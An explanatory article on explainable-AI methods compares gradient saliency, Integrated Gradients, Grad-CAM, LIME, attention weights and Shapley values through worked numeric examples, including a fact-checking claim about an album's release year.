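# What highlights and Shapley values show about an AI model's predictions, and what they leave out

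## The explanations compared and the three questions asked of them

Explainable AI is the part of machine-learning research that tries to account for a trained model's outputs in terms a person can follow. The model may estimate whether a borrower will repay, sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or check a sentence against a document. Two of the most common kinds of explanation are highlights, which mark the parts of the input that mattered, and attributions, which give each part a number. The best-known attributions use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Other explanations set out steps from the input to the answer. Calling all of these "explanations" causes a lot of confusion because they contain different information.

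Mathematically, a trained model is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, made up of features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and returns an output *f*(*x*). In work on attribution, a feature is one part of the input, such as a word, a region of an image, or an applicant's income. (Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also use "feature" for a pattern of internal activity.) The output is often a label, but the model normally computes a number to produce it, and an attribution usually divides up that number. For example, a fact-checking model that answers "supported" may have computed a probability of 0.92 for that label.

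The function needs explaining because nobody wrote it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people design the training procedure and so specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Anyone can run the finished function on an input and see the output, but that doesn't show why the function produced it.

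An explanation can be local, about a single output (why this applicant scored 0.31), or global, about the model's behaviour over all its inputs (how scores change with income in general). A feature's local and global importance can differ. Length of employment, for example, may have little effect on scores across all of a lender's applications but still decide the outcome of one application in which everything else is borderline. Highlights and Shapley attributions are local in their basic form, though people often average many of them to get a global picture.

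### The album example

*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) gives an example that can illustrate every kind of explanation. A system receives a short text and a claim, and must decide whether the text supports the claim. The text first introduces *No Way Out* as the debut studio album of the rapper Puff Daddy. The next sentence begins "It was released on July 1, 1997" and names the record label. The claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The correct answer is "supported".

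Tan took the case from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a well-known collection of such problems. People produced its 185,445 claims by rewriting sentences from Wikipedia, sometimes changing the meaning, and then checked the claims against Wikipedia's text. Each claim is supported, refuted, or impossible to settle from the available information.

*Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets of explanations, defines highlights as subsets of the input (words, phrases or sentences) that explain a prediction. For the album claim, a highlight might mark just the sentence with the date. Tan rightly lists both sentences as evidence, because the dated sentence refers to the album only as "it", and someone who saw only that sentence could not tell what came out in July 1997.

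An attribution gives every feature a score. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes the scores for a text of *n* words as a list (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *a*ᵢ is a real number estimating how important word *i* was to the prediction. In an invented example, the "1997" in the text might get +0.20, the "1997" in the claim +0.12, "released" +0.08, "debut" 0 and "Family" −0.01, where a positive score means that the word pushed the output towards "supported". Anyone can turn these scores into a highlight by keeping only the words above some threshold, but the scores can't be recovered from the highlight because it omits their sizes and signs.

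A procedural explanation gives the steps that lead from input to output. In Tan's album example, the steps are that "it" in the second sentence refers to *No Way Out*, that "on July 1, 1997" is when it was released, and that the year of release was therefore 1997. Tan notes that this explanation is incomplete because it doesn't define "year" or state that "1997" is one. He calls it a "proximal mechanism" and reserves "procedure" for rules that a person could apply mechanically. The broader term "procedural explanation" covers both.

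Tan wrote those steps himself. They are his reasons for thinking that the label fits the text, and they don't necessarily describe what any model did. Some steps that are meant to describe a model are written reasoning, which a language model writes out before or after its answer. Others are traced computations, which researchers work out by examining and altering the model's internal states. A model could produce Tan's three steps word for word as written reasoning while its internal computation did something else.

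These forms differ in how much they help predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked a language model to predict how three other models would answer a further question about a passage, with and without an explanation of each model's answer to an earlier question. Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly right predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential word or short span raised or lowered it by about one point at most. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24 points. Much of what the reasoning supplied was information about the passage rather than the particular model, since the gain fell only from 24 points to about 18 when Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict the others' answers.

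### Three questions

Someone who looks at an explanation may want to know what the output depends on, what steps the model took to reach it, or whether it is correct.

Dependence is about how the output would change if the input were different, for instance whether the label would change if the text had "1998" instead of "1997". The steps are what happens between input and output. Correctness is about whether the output matches the facts, which a person may be able to check without knowing that the model exists, for example by looking up the album's release date in good music trade records.

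A model might label the album claim "supported", and a highlight might correctly show that it relied on the dated sentence. The model may have connected "it" to the album and compared the years, or it may have measured how many words the claim shares with the text, which in this case is most of them. The label and the highlight would be the same either way. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models can give identical outputs on every input while computing them in radically different ways, some of them brittle.

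Changing a digit in the claim can show the difference. "1998 was the year *No Way Out* was released" shares almost all its words with the original, but the text contradicts it. Measures of shared vocabulary do badly on such claims. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), one such measure averaged higher on claims that the evidence contradicted (0.890) than on claims that it supported (0.780), using examples constructed for the test. Trained models sometimes make the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, trained a small language model to check claims and sorted its errors. On general claims, the most common error was to answer "supported" because of surface similarity, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. They inferred this cause from the model's predictions and did not directly observe the steps that led to them.

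The output might not depend on the text at all. The album might have been in the model's training data, and the model could then label the claim from memory. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) cites earlier doubts about whether fact-checking models use the evidence supplied to them. In its own tests, language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence chosen by human annotators than with automatically retrieved documents. The text therefore made a difference to those models on average, but a local explanation concerns the label of one particular claim, and the average does not show whether the text affected that label.

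Good steps do not guarantee a true conclusion either, because the text itself may be wrong. The text gives the album's release date as July 1, 1997, but the date now usually given is July 22. The difference doesn't matter for a claim about the year. But if the claim were that the album came out on July 1, a model could resolve the pronoun, read off the date and answer "supported" without a single faulty step, and the claim would be false. The answer would still count as right by the dataset's standard, because Thorne and colleagues asked their annotators whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim, and asked them to leave out their own knowledge of the world.

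A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. Rao and Callison-Burch give their small verifier the claim that water boils at 100°C and a document that puts the boiling point at 212°F. Its written reasoning includes the false statement that 100°C is equivalent to 100°F, but two sentences later it gives the correct conversion, and the verdict, "supports", is right. A specialised verifier with seven times as many parameters wrongly rejected the claim. A reader who chose between the two verdicts by the quality of the reasoning might well have rejected the correct one.

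The first system that Thorne and colleagues built for their dataset often gave the right answer with the wrong evidence. It ranked candidate sentences by how many distinctive words they shared with the claim. It labeled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to supply the right evidence. For roughly one claim in five, the label was right but the sentences offered did not adequately support it. The system dates from 2018, so its scores don't indicate how well current systems perform, but the gap shows that label accuracy doesn't measure whether the evidence is right.

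### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers do harm when they conflate the two, since an explanation can have either without the other. Tan's steps for the album claim are highly plausible, but they would be unfaithful as an explanation of a model that counts shared words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, whether or not the model was right.

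Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are an excellent guide to whether a model's output is correct but no guide to what the output depends on or how the model reached it. The system displays a heat map, a text with its supposedly important words coloured in. It colours random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking heat maps would accompany correct outputs. Yet every heat map would be false as an account of the model. A rise in users' accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

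### Who asks which question

A developer mostly wants to know about dependence and steps, because both affect how the model will behave on new inputs. If a claim checker scores well on tests because of shared vocabulary, it may miss an altered date, and the developer would want to know that before someone submits such a claim. Barez and colleagues consider attributions useful for this sort of debugging and for a first audit, but not enough on their own to explain the model's internal computation.

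An auditor checking a lender for discrimination first asks about dependence, meaning whether the score changes with the applicant's sex or ethnic origin, or with a proxy for them such as a postcode. If it does, the auditor has something to investigate, and the exact steps the model took may not matter much at that stage.

A person refused a loan wants to know which facts counted against them and whether the refusal was right. An attribution can help answer the first question without answering the second. Suppose it gives most of the weight to a low income, but a clerk left a zero off the income figure. The attribution would accurately describe what the model did with that figure, but it would not show that the figure was wrong.

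Fact-checkers first want to know whether a claim is true, but Sun observes that they also care how a system derived its verdict, because they have to decide whether to rely on it. The stakes of that decision are higher in court. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. Legal consequences depend on whether that belief is right, and they suggest that a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst case.

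## Highlights and how they are computed

Most highlights begin as scores for every word or pixel. There are many ways to calculate these scores, and each gives a highlight a different meaning. One method may highlight words that would change the output if altered slightly, while another may highlight words that would change it if deleted, and these are not always the same words.

The difference appears even in a function simple enough to check by hand, such as the product of two features, *f* = *x*₁·*x*₂. At the input (2, 3), the output is 6.

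### Gradient saliency

The gradient of a function is its list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when its feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the product, the slope for *x*₁ is *x*₂, which is 3, and the slope for *x*₂ is *x*₁, which is 2, so the gradient at this input is (3, 2). Raising *x*₁ from 2 to 2.01, for example, raises the output from 6 to 6.03.

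*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses gradients, or slopes, to compute highlights for image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is roughly linear near any one image, so the slopes there can serve as the weights. The method starts with the network's score for one class, such as "dog", before the network converts its scores into probabilities. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of that score for each pixel's three colour values. The method then drops the signs and keeps the largest of the three slopes for each pixel.

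A bright pixel in the resulting "saliency map" means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. It doesn't mean that the pixel raised the score, or that the score would be lower without it.

The slope can also be zero for a feature that affected the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the output is 1 entirely because of that feature, but the slope is zero, so the saliency map would be blank.

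Saliency maps of images also tend to be speckled, because slopes can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels. A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps. It requires one backward pass for each noisy copy. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the signed average is the gradient of a blurred version of the model. A SmoothGrad map therefore shows the slopes of a slightly different function.

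### Gradient times input

A simple next step is to multiply each slope by the feature's value. For the product, this gives scores of 3 × 2 = 6 for *x*₁ and 2 × 3 = 6 for *x*₂. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the result as an approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The approximation assumes that the slope stays the same between the current value and zero, so it is inaccurate if the function curves in that range.

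*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to show why multiplying each slope by its input matters. Suppose a person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so anyone with a spare dollar should put it into the second. But if the person has invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. The slopes are therefore useful for deciding what to change, while the products explain where the total came from.

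The contributions add up to the total in the investment example, but in *x*₁·*x*₂ they add up to 12, twice the output. Setting either feature to zero takes the output from 6 to 0, so each 6 correctly describes the effect of removing one feature, but the two 6s can't both be shares of the output.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to produce scores that do add up. It needs a baseline, *x*′, which is a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. The method moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

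IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the product example with the baseline (0, 0), the point at α is (2α, 3α). The slope for *x*₁ there is 3α, which averages 1.5 from baseline to input, so the score for *x*₁ is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The slope for *x*₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so its score is 1 × 3 = 3. The scores sum to 6.

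Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property they call completeness. A score of 3 for a feature means that changes in that feature contributed 3 units of this difference as both features rose together from the baseline.

A computer approximates the integral by adding up slopes at several points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, and they advise developers to check the sum and use more points if it is off. For the product example, their formula gives (3.15, 3.15) with 20 points, which is 5% too high, and (6, 6) with a single point, which is the same result as gradient times input.

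The scores depend heavily on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is near zero, but more than one baseline can meet that condition. The product, for example, is zero at both (0, 0) and (2, 0). With (2, 0) as the baseline, *x*₁ doesn't change and gets nothing, while *x*₂ gets the full 6. The researchers also want the baseline to carry no signal of its own, and for images they use a black picture. A pixel that is already black is then the same in the baseline and the image, so its score is zero even if the model relies on its being black. Other choices include a blurred copy of the image, or many training examples with the scores averaged.

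The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the usual baseline for text sets all of them to zero. No actual word is represented by all zeros, but Sundararajan and colleagues say the baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

The straight line is also a choice. If *x*₂ rises to 3 first, the output stays at 0 and then climbs to 6 as *x*₁ rises, so the attributions are (6, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from four other sets of conditions.

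### Why three sound calculations give three answers

The three calculations give (3, 2), (6, 6) and (3, 3) for the same function at the same input, and all three are arithmetically correct. The gradient describes how the output responds to small changes around (2, 3). Gradient times input estimates the effect of removing one feature while the other stays. Integrated Gradients divides the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline among the features.

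Removing *x*₁ lowers the output by 6, removing *x*₂ lowers it by 6, and removing both also lowers it by 6. No pair of scores can match all three effects, because each score would have to be 6 and their sum would also have to be 6. The output comes from the combination of the two features, which a list with one number per feature cannot represent. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the methods they compare, including gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and removing one feature at a time, match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. In that case, the methods all agree.

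The same thing happens in real networks. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues compared two highlights of an image of a zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the blank space in the middle, but scoring each pixel by removing it alone did not. When they deleted pixels in the order of each ranking, the output changed faster at first with the one-at-a-time ranking, but Integrated Gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. They suggest that each pixel in the middle matters little alone, but many of them matter a lot together.

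### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that also uses gradients, but takes them partway through the network instead of at the pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a set of grids, each recording how strongly one pattern is present in each part of the image. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, each grid had 14 × 14 cells.

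The method first calculates the slope of the chosen class's score with respect to every cell of every grid *A*ᵏ. It averages the slopes over each grid to get one weight αₖ per pattern. It then adds up the grids using those weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

Finally, it stretches the small map to the size of the image. A region is bright if the patterns there, on balance, raise the score for the chosen class. Suppose a cell contains two patterns at strengths 4 and 6, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. The total is −1, so the cell shows as zero and looks the same as a cell with no patterns. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because those regions probably belong to other classes.

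The user can choose any class, including one that the network did not predict. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM marks the cat when the user asks about "tiger cat" and the dog when the user asks about "boxer". Earlier methods that worked on pixels gave nearly identical pictures for both. Grad-CAM's map is coarser, however, because it covers the whole image with only 196 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that the map finds the cat but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They therefore multiply it by a sharper pixel map, which highlights the stripes and pointed ears.

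### LIME

All the methods so far need access to the inside of the model. Another approach is to alter the input and see how the output changes. The simplest version covers one part of the input at a time and records how much the score drops, but the result depends on the size of the covered part. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the highlight fell on the main subject of a photograph only when the covering patch was large.

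LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes parts in many combinations. For a text, it makes a large number of copies with different words missing and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then fits a small linear model *g*, which predicts the large model's output from a list *z* of ones and zeros that records which words are present. In Sarpong and Commey's notation, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

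Σ π(*z*)·(*f*(*x* with only the words in *z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

where π(*z*) is the weight of a copy and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that keeps the linear model simple, usually by limiting it to a few words. The coefficients of *g* are the scores. A marked word is therefore one whose presence raises the output of the linear stand-in, averaged over the copies that LIME happened to make.

The product example has only four copies. The output is 6 when both features are present and 0 when either is missing. If all four copies count equally and there is no penalty, the best fit is *g* = −1.5 + 3*z*₁ + 3*z*₂, so the scores are (3, 3). This fit isn't very good, since *g* predicts 4.5 for the original input instead of 6. If the original instead has a weight of 1, each copy with one feature missing has a weight of 0.5, and the empty copy has a weight of 0.1, the best fit becomes *g* = −4 + 4.8*z*₁ +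 4.8*z*₂, and the scores rise to (4.8, 4.8). They approach (6, 6) as the weight of the empty copy approaches zero. LIME's scores can therefore move from one of the earlier answers to another depending on which copies count as close.

### Attention weights

Most current language models are transformers, which process a text by repeatedly updating a list of numbers for each word. In each update, the model takes a weighted average of information from the words available to it. The weights, called attention weights, sum to one for each word being updated. Using them as highlights is tempting because the model already calculates them.

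An attention weight of 0.6 on "1997" means that 60% of the weighting in one average went to that word. A large model computes thousands of such averages for each word, so anyone making a highlight has to pick some or combine them. Attention rollout, a common way to combine them, multiplies the weights from successive layers and adjusts for the information that skips the averaging step.

Attention weights also don't reflect the size of what they multiply. A weight of 0.8 on a list of numbers with length 0.1 contributes less to the average than a weight of 0.2 on one with length 2. Some methods correct for this by measuring the length after the weighting. Even then, information can take other routes through the network, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned early on that looking only at attention gives an incomplete picture. Barez and colleagues note that the spread of transformers set off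 a debate about whether attention could explain a model's internals. Much of the debate was about a finding that Sarpong and Commey also stress, that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

### Selecting first and predicting second

All of these methods try to work out what mattered to a model after it has made its prediction. The alternative is to build the model so that it has to rely on the highlight. In a select-then-predict design, a selector module chooses part of the input as the highlight, and a predictor module receives only that part and assigns the label.

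Designers often train the two modules together, using the correct labels and a penalty for selecting too much text. The selector learns to pass on whatever helps the predictor get the label right, without anyone marking the important passages by hand. Selection is all or nothing, so it provides no gradient for ordinary training to use. Designers therefore try random selections and reward the ones that work, or use a smooth approximation. They can also take the highest-scoring words from any of the earlier methods and train a separate classifier on those words alone.

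Highlights have an unusually definite meaning here because the predictor receives only the highlighted text. For the album claim, the selector might pass on only the sentence that begins "It was released on July 1, 1997", so the predictor could not use the sentence that names the album. But the selector processes the whole text, so changing an unhighlighted sentence can still affect the label by changing the selection.

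Highlights also don't show how much each marked feature contributed. In the product example, a predictor that sees only one of the two numbers can't multiply them, so the selector has to pass on both, and the highlight would mark both features.

### From scores to a highlight

Every method above except select-then-predict designs produces numbers, and someone has to decide how to display them. With the invented scores for the album claim, a threshold of 0.10 marks "1997" in both the text and the claim, and a threshold of 0.05 adds "released". Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around objects by keeping everything above 15% of the map's highest value. Simonyan and colleagues took the top 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background. Because the saliency map might cover only the most distinctive part of the object, they then used colour to extend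 the marked area to the rest of it, so their final outline includes pixels with low scores.

Both thresholds are relative to the image, so they mark something however weak the scores are. If the highest score on a map is 0.001, the 15% rule still produces a highlight, and it can look as strong as one on a map where the highest score is 0.9. Colour scales have the same effect when the software stretches each map to fill the full range from pale to dark.

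A highlight map also loses the sign of each score if it shows only absolute values. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs. The edges of the lesions had positive scores and their interiors had negative ones, which suggested that the network was relying mainly on the boundaries. A map of absolute values would have shown each lesion as one important patch.

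Displays that show the sign follow no fixed colour convention. Sundararajan and colleagues used green for positive and red for negative on retinal images, but red for positive and blue for negative on text in the same paper. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks the evidence for a class in some panels and blue marks it in others.

Highlights usually don't show the baseline. A reader who sees *x*₂ marked and *x*₁ unmarked can't tell that the comparison started from (2, 0), or that both inputs would have been marked equally if it had started from (0, 0).

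### Language models and long outputs

Researchers still use these calculations on large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token has its own probability given everything before it, so there is no single score to explain as there is for a classifier's label. Researchers therefore have to choose which part of the answer to explain and turn it into a number, commonly the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the passage it wrote.

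The features are often larger units, such as a retrieved document, an example or an earlier message. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes "context attribution", which scores each unit of the material supplied to the model. One way to check the scores is to remove the top-ranked units and see how far the probability of the original answer falls.

Using units larger than tokens saves a lot of computing. For a translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps of Integrated Gradients for every output token. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 30,000 to 300,000 gradient calculations. Removing tokens one at a time from a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 extra runs, but if the prompt has 40 sentences, removing them one at a time takes only 40. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025)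 scores sentences for this reason, following earlier work.

Language models, unlike classifiers, take their own earlier words as input, and that paper also deals with the problem this causes. Suppose someone supplies the album text and asks how old *No Way Out* was in 2007. The model writes that the album came out in 1997 and was therefore ten years old. By the time it writes "ten", it can take the year from its own previous clause, so a method that adds up only the prompt's direct influence on each token will give the supplied text too little credit. The paper's method, CAGE, builds a graph of influences that includes the generated text and follows the paths back to the prompt. To take invented numbers, if 70% of the influence on "ten" comes from the generated "1997", and 90% of the influence on "1997" comes from the supplied text, then the supplied text gets 63% of the credit for "ten"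 by this route.

Conversations in which a model uses tools, such as a search engine, have longer chains of sources. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a passage back through earlier turns until it reaches text that the user or the system supplied. If it follows *k* sources at each of *d* steps, it needs on the order of *kᵈ* attribution calls in the worst case, or 125 for five sources and three steps. In practice the number is much smaller, because the method never attributes the same passage twice and links a tool's result to the request that produced it without an attribution call. On the fastest model tested, attribution without this recursive tracing took 0.14 seconds per passage. The models tested had up to about 8 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a single graphics card.

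Some of the methods that need the least compute don't run the language model. The fastest scorer in *Tokengeist*'s tests uses a small separate model to compare the meaning of texts, and took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per passage. To shorten prompts, *FrugalPrompt* (2025) scores each token with small encoder models and methods that build on attention. A highlight based on such scores describes the similarity of two passages, or the behaviour of the small model, and would be the same whichever large model had written the answer, though the scores may well be good at finding relevant text.

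Another reason to use a stand-in is that gradients and attention weights require access to the model's internal numbers, which the companies behind many leading models don't release. An outside user can still remove parts of the prompt and compare the answers, but has to decide what counts as the same answer. Without the dated sentence, a model might write "in 1997" instead of "on July 1, 1997". The probability of the original wording would have dropped sharply, even though the model still gave the right year.

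## Shapley values and how they divide a prediction among features

When a model multiplies two features, the result is hard to divide between them because neither contributes anything without the other. People who earn money together have the same problem dividing it, and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in the early 1950s.

### Shapley's game

A coalitional game consists of a set *N* of *n* players and a function *v* that gives the worth of every coalition, meaning any group of players, including the empty one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the company has two employees, Ann and Ben. It makes 10 when only Ann works, 20 when only Ben works, 60 when both work and nothing when neither does.

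A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the coalition's worth rises when that player joins. If Ann arrives first, she adds 10 and Ben then adds 50. If Ben arrives first, he adds 20 and Ann then adds 40. The Shapley value is the average over all orders of arrival, so Ann gets 25 and Ben gets 35. In general, the share of player *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

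where the sum runs over every coalition *S* that doesn't include *i*. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. With three players, that proportion is a third for the empty coalition, a sixth for each coalition of one and a third for the coalition of two.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the worth of the full group, minus the worth of the empty group if that isn't zero. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who would add the same amount to every coalition. The null player axiom requires that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Additivity requires that when the same players play two games, such as Monday's work and Tuesday's work, each player's share of the combined proceeds is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

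The company example shows why only one division satisfies these axioms. The company's profit consists of 10 that it makes whenever Ann works, 20 whenever Ben works, and 30 only when both do. Ben adds nothing to the 10, so all of it goes to Ann, and the 20 goes to Ben for the same reason. They are interchangeable in producing the 30, so symmetry gives them 15 each. Additivity then gives Ann a total of 25 and Ben 35. Sarpong and Commey describe the general version of this argument, which works because every game is a sum of parts like these, some of which may be negative.

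The equal split of the 30 comes from the symmetry axiom. Nothing in the company's accounts shows that Ann and Ben were each responsible for half of it.

### From games to models

*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for these explanations, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using Shapley values to explain model predictions, in 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized the idea as SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that LIME and five other methods explain a prediction with the same kind of formula, a starting value plus one score for each feature that is present. They proved that, among scores of this kind, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The starting value and the scores add up to the model's output. A feature that is missing from the input gets zero. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least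 as much to every coalition as before, the feature's score does not fall.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's theorem. It uses the function *x*₁·*x*₂·*x*₃ at (1, 1, 1), with data in which each feature is almost always 0. Always adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and scoring each by its marginal contribution gives nearly all of the output to *x*₃. Shapley values give about a third to each feature, yet both methods have the three properties. Restoring symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had dropped because they thought it was redundant, fixes the theorem.

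A company can open with one employee absent, but a model with two inputs can't run on one. Someone therefore has to choose a value function, which defines what the model "outputs" when only some of the features are known. The axioms apply only after that choice. Many games can be defined for the same model, each with its own Shapley value, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi say that the uniqueness result becomes meaningless for model explanation. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) concludes that no method of sharing can make up for a badly chosen value function.

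### One model and two sets of scores

For example, the model *f* = 10*x*₁ + 20*x*₂ + 30*x*₁*x*₂ outputs 60 at the input (1, 1). The simplest value function replaces every unknown feature with its value in a baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), the outputs for the four coalitions are 0, 10, 20 and 60, the same as in the company example, so the scores are 25 for *x*₁ and 35 for *x*₂.

Another option is to average over the values that an unknown feature might have. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other. With neither feature known, the expected output is the average of 0, 10, 20 and 60, which is 22.5. With only *x*₁ = 1 known, it is the average of 10 and 60, or 35. With only *x*₂ = 1 known, it is the average of 20 and 60, or 40. This gives the following marginal contributions.

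| Value function | Order | *x*₁ adds | *x*₂ adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | *x*₁ first | 10 − 0 = 10 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 60 |
| | *x*₂ first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 0 = 20 | 60 |
| | **Shapley value** | **25** | **35** | **60** |
| Even odds | *x*₁ first | 35 − 22.5 = 12.5 | 60 − 35 = 25 | 37.5 |
| | *x*₂ first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 40 − 22.5 = 17.5 | 37.5 |
| | **Shapley value** | **16.25** | **21.25** | **37.5** |

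The two features split the interaction term, 30*x*₁*x*₂, equally in both cases. From the zero baseline it contributes 30, so each feature gets 15 on top of its own 10 or 20. At even odds the term averages 7.5, so only 22.5 is left to share, or 11.25 each. The other two terms are 5 and 10 above their averages, which brings the scores to 16.25 and 21.25. The scores don't show that there was an interaction, since the model 25*x*₁ + 35*x*₂ would also get 25 and 35 from the zero baseline.

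The model and the input are the same in both cases, but the 25 is part of the difference between this output and the output for (0, 0), while the 16.25 is part of its difference from the average output.

A zero baseline can be particularly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe two linear models that always give the same output but use opposite codes for a person's sex. The same man's sex gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if they are coded as 1. Being able to choose the baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant may want to know only about things they can change. A baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero and divides the whole difference in prediction among the other features.

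Integrated Gradients also gives 25 and 35 for this model from the zero baseline, but the two methods don't always agree. For (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ at (5, 1), the output is 216. Sundararajan and Najmi calculate Shapley values of 170 and 46, compared with 180 and 36 from Integrated Gradients. Shapley values switch each feature from its baseline to its actual value in a single jump, while Integrated Gradients moves both features gradually together.

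### Correlated features

In the example with even odds, knowing one feature gives no information about the other. Real features are rarely independent, and when they are related, there are two main ways to average over the unknown ones.

The conditional value function is *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S], the expected output among cases that share the known values. For example, if a loan applicant is known to be 19 years old, it averages the model's output over the employment histories of 19-year-olds. The interventional value function, also called marginal, draws the unknown features from the whole data set regardless of the known ones, so it might pair the age of 19 with thirty years of employment. The two functions agree when the features are independent.

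Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the 10-20-30 model are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The average output is now 30. Under the conditional value function, knowing either feature reveals the other, so the expected output rises to 60. Whichever feature comes first gets all 30 of the increase, and the scores are 15 and 15. The interventional value function still gives 35 when only *x*₁ is known and 40 when only *x*₂ is known, because it averages over both values of the other feature. The marginal contribution of *x*₁ is 5 when it comes first and 20 when it comes second, and that of *x*₂ is 10 when first and 25 when second, so the scores are 12.5 and 17.5.

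Both results have drawbacks. The conditional scores don't show that the model gives twice as much weight to *x*₂ alone as to *x*₁ alone. The interventional scores rely on the model's outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur. A model trained on this data would have had no examples of them, so its outputs there could have been almost anything.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a more extreme example. The model is *f* = *x*₁, so it ignores *x*₂, but the two features are again always equal, so knowing *x*₂ is as good as knowing *x*₁. The conditional score for *x*₂ is *x*₁/2 − 1/4, or +0.25 when both features are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0. The interventional score for *x*₂ is always zero.

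### The arguments for each value function

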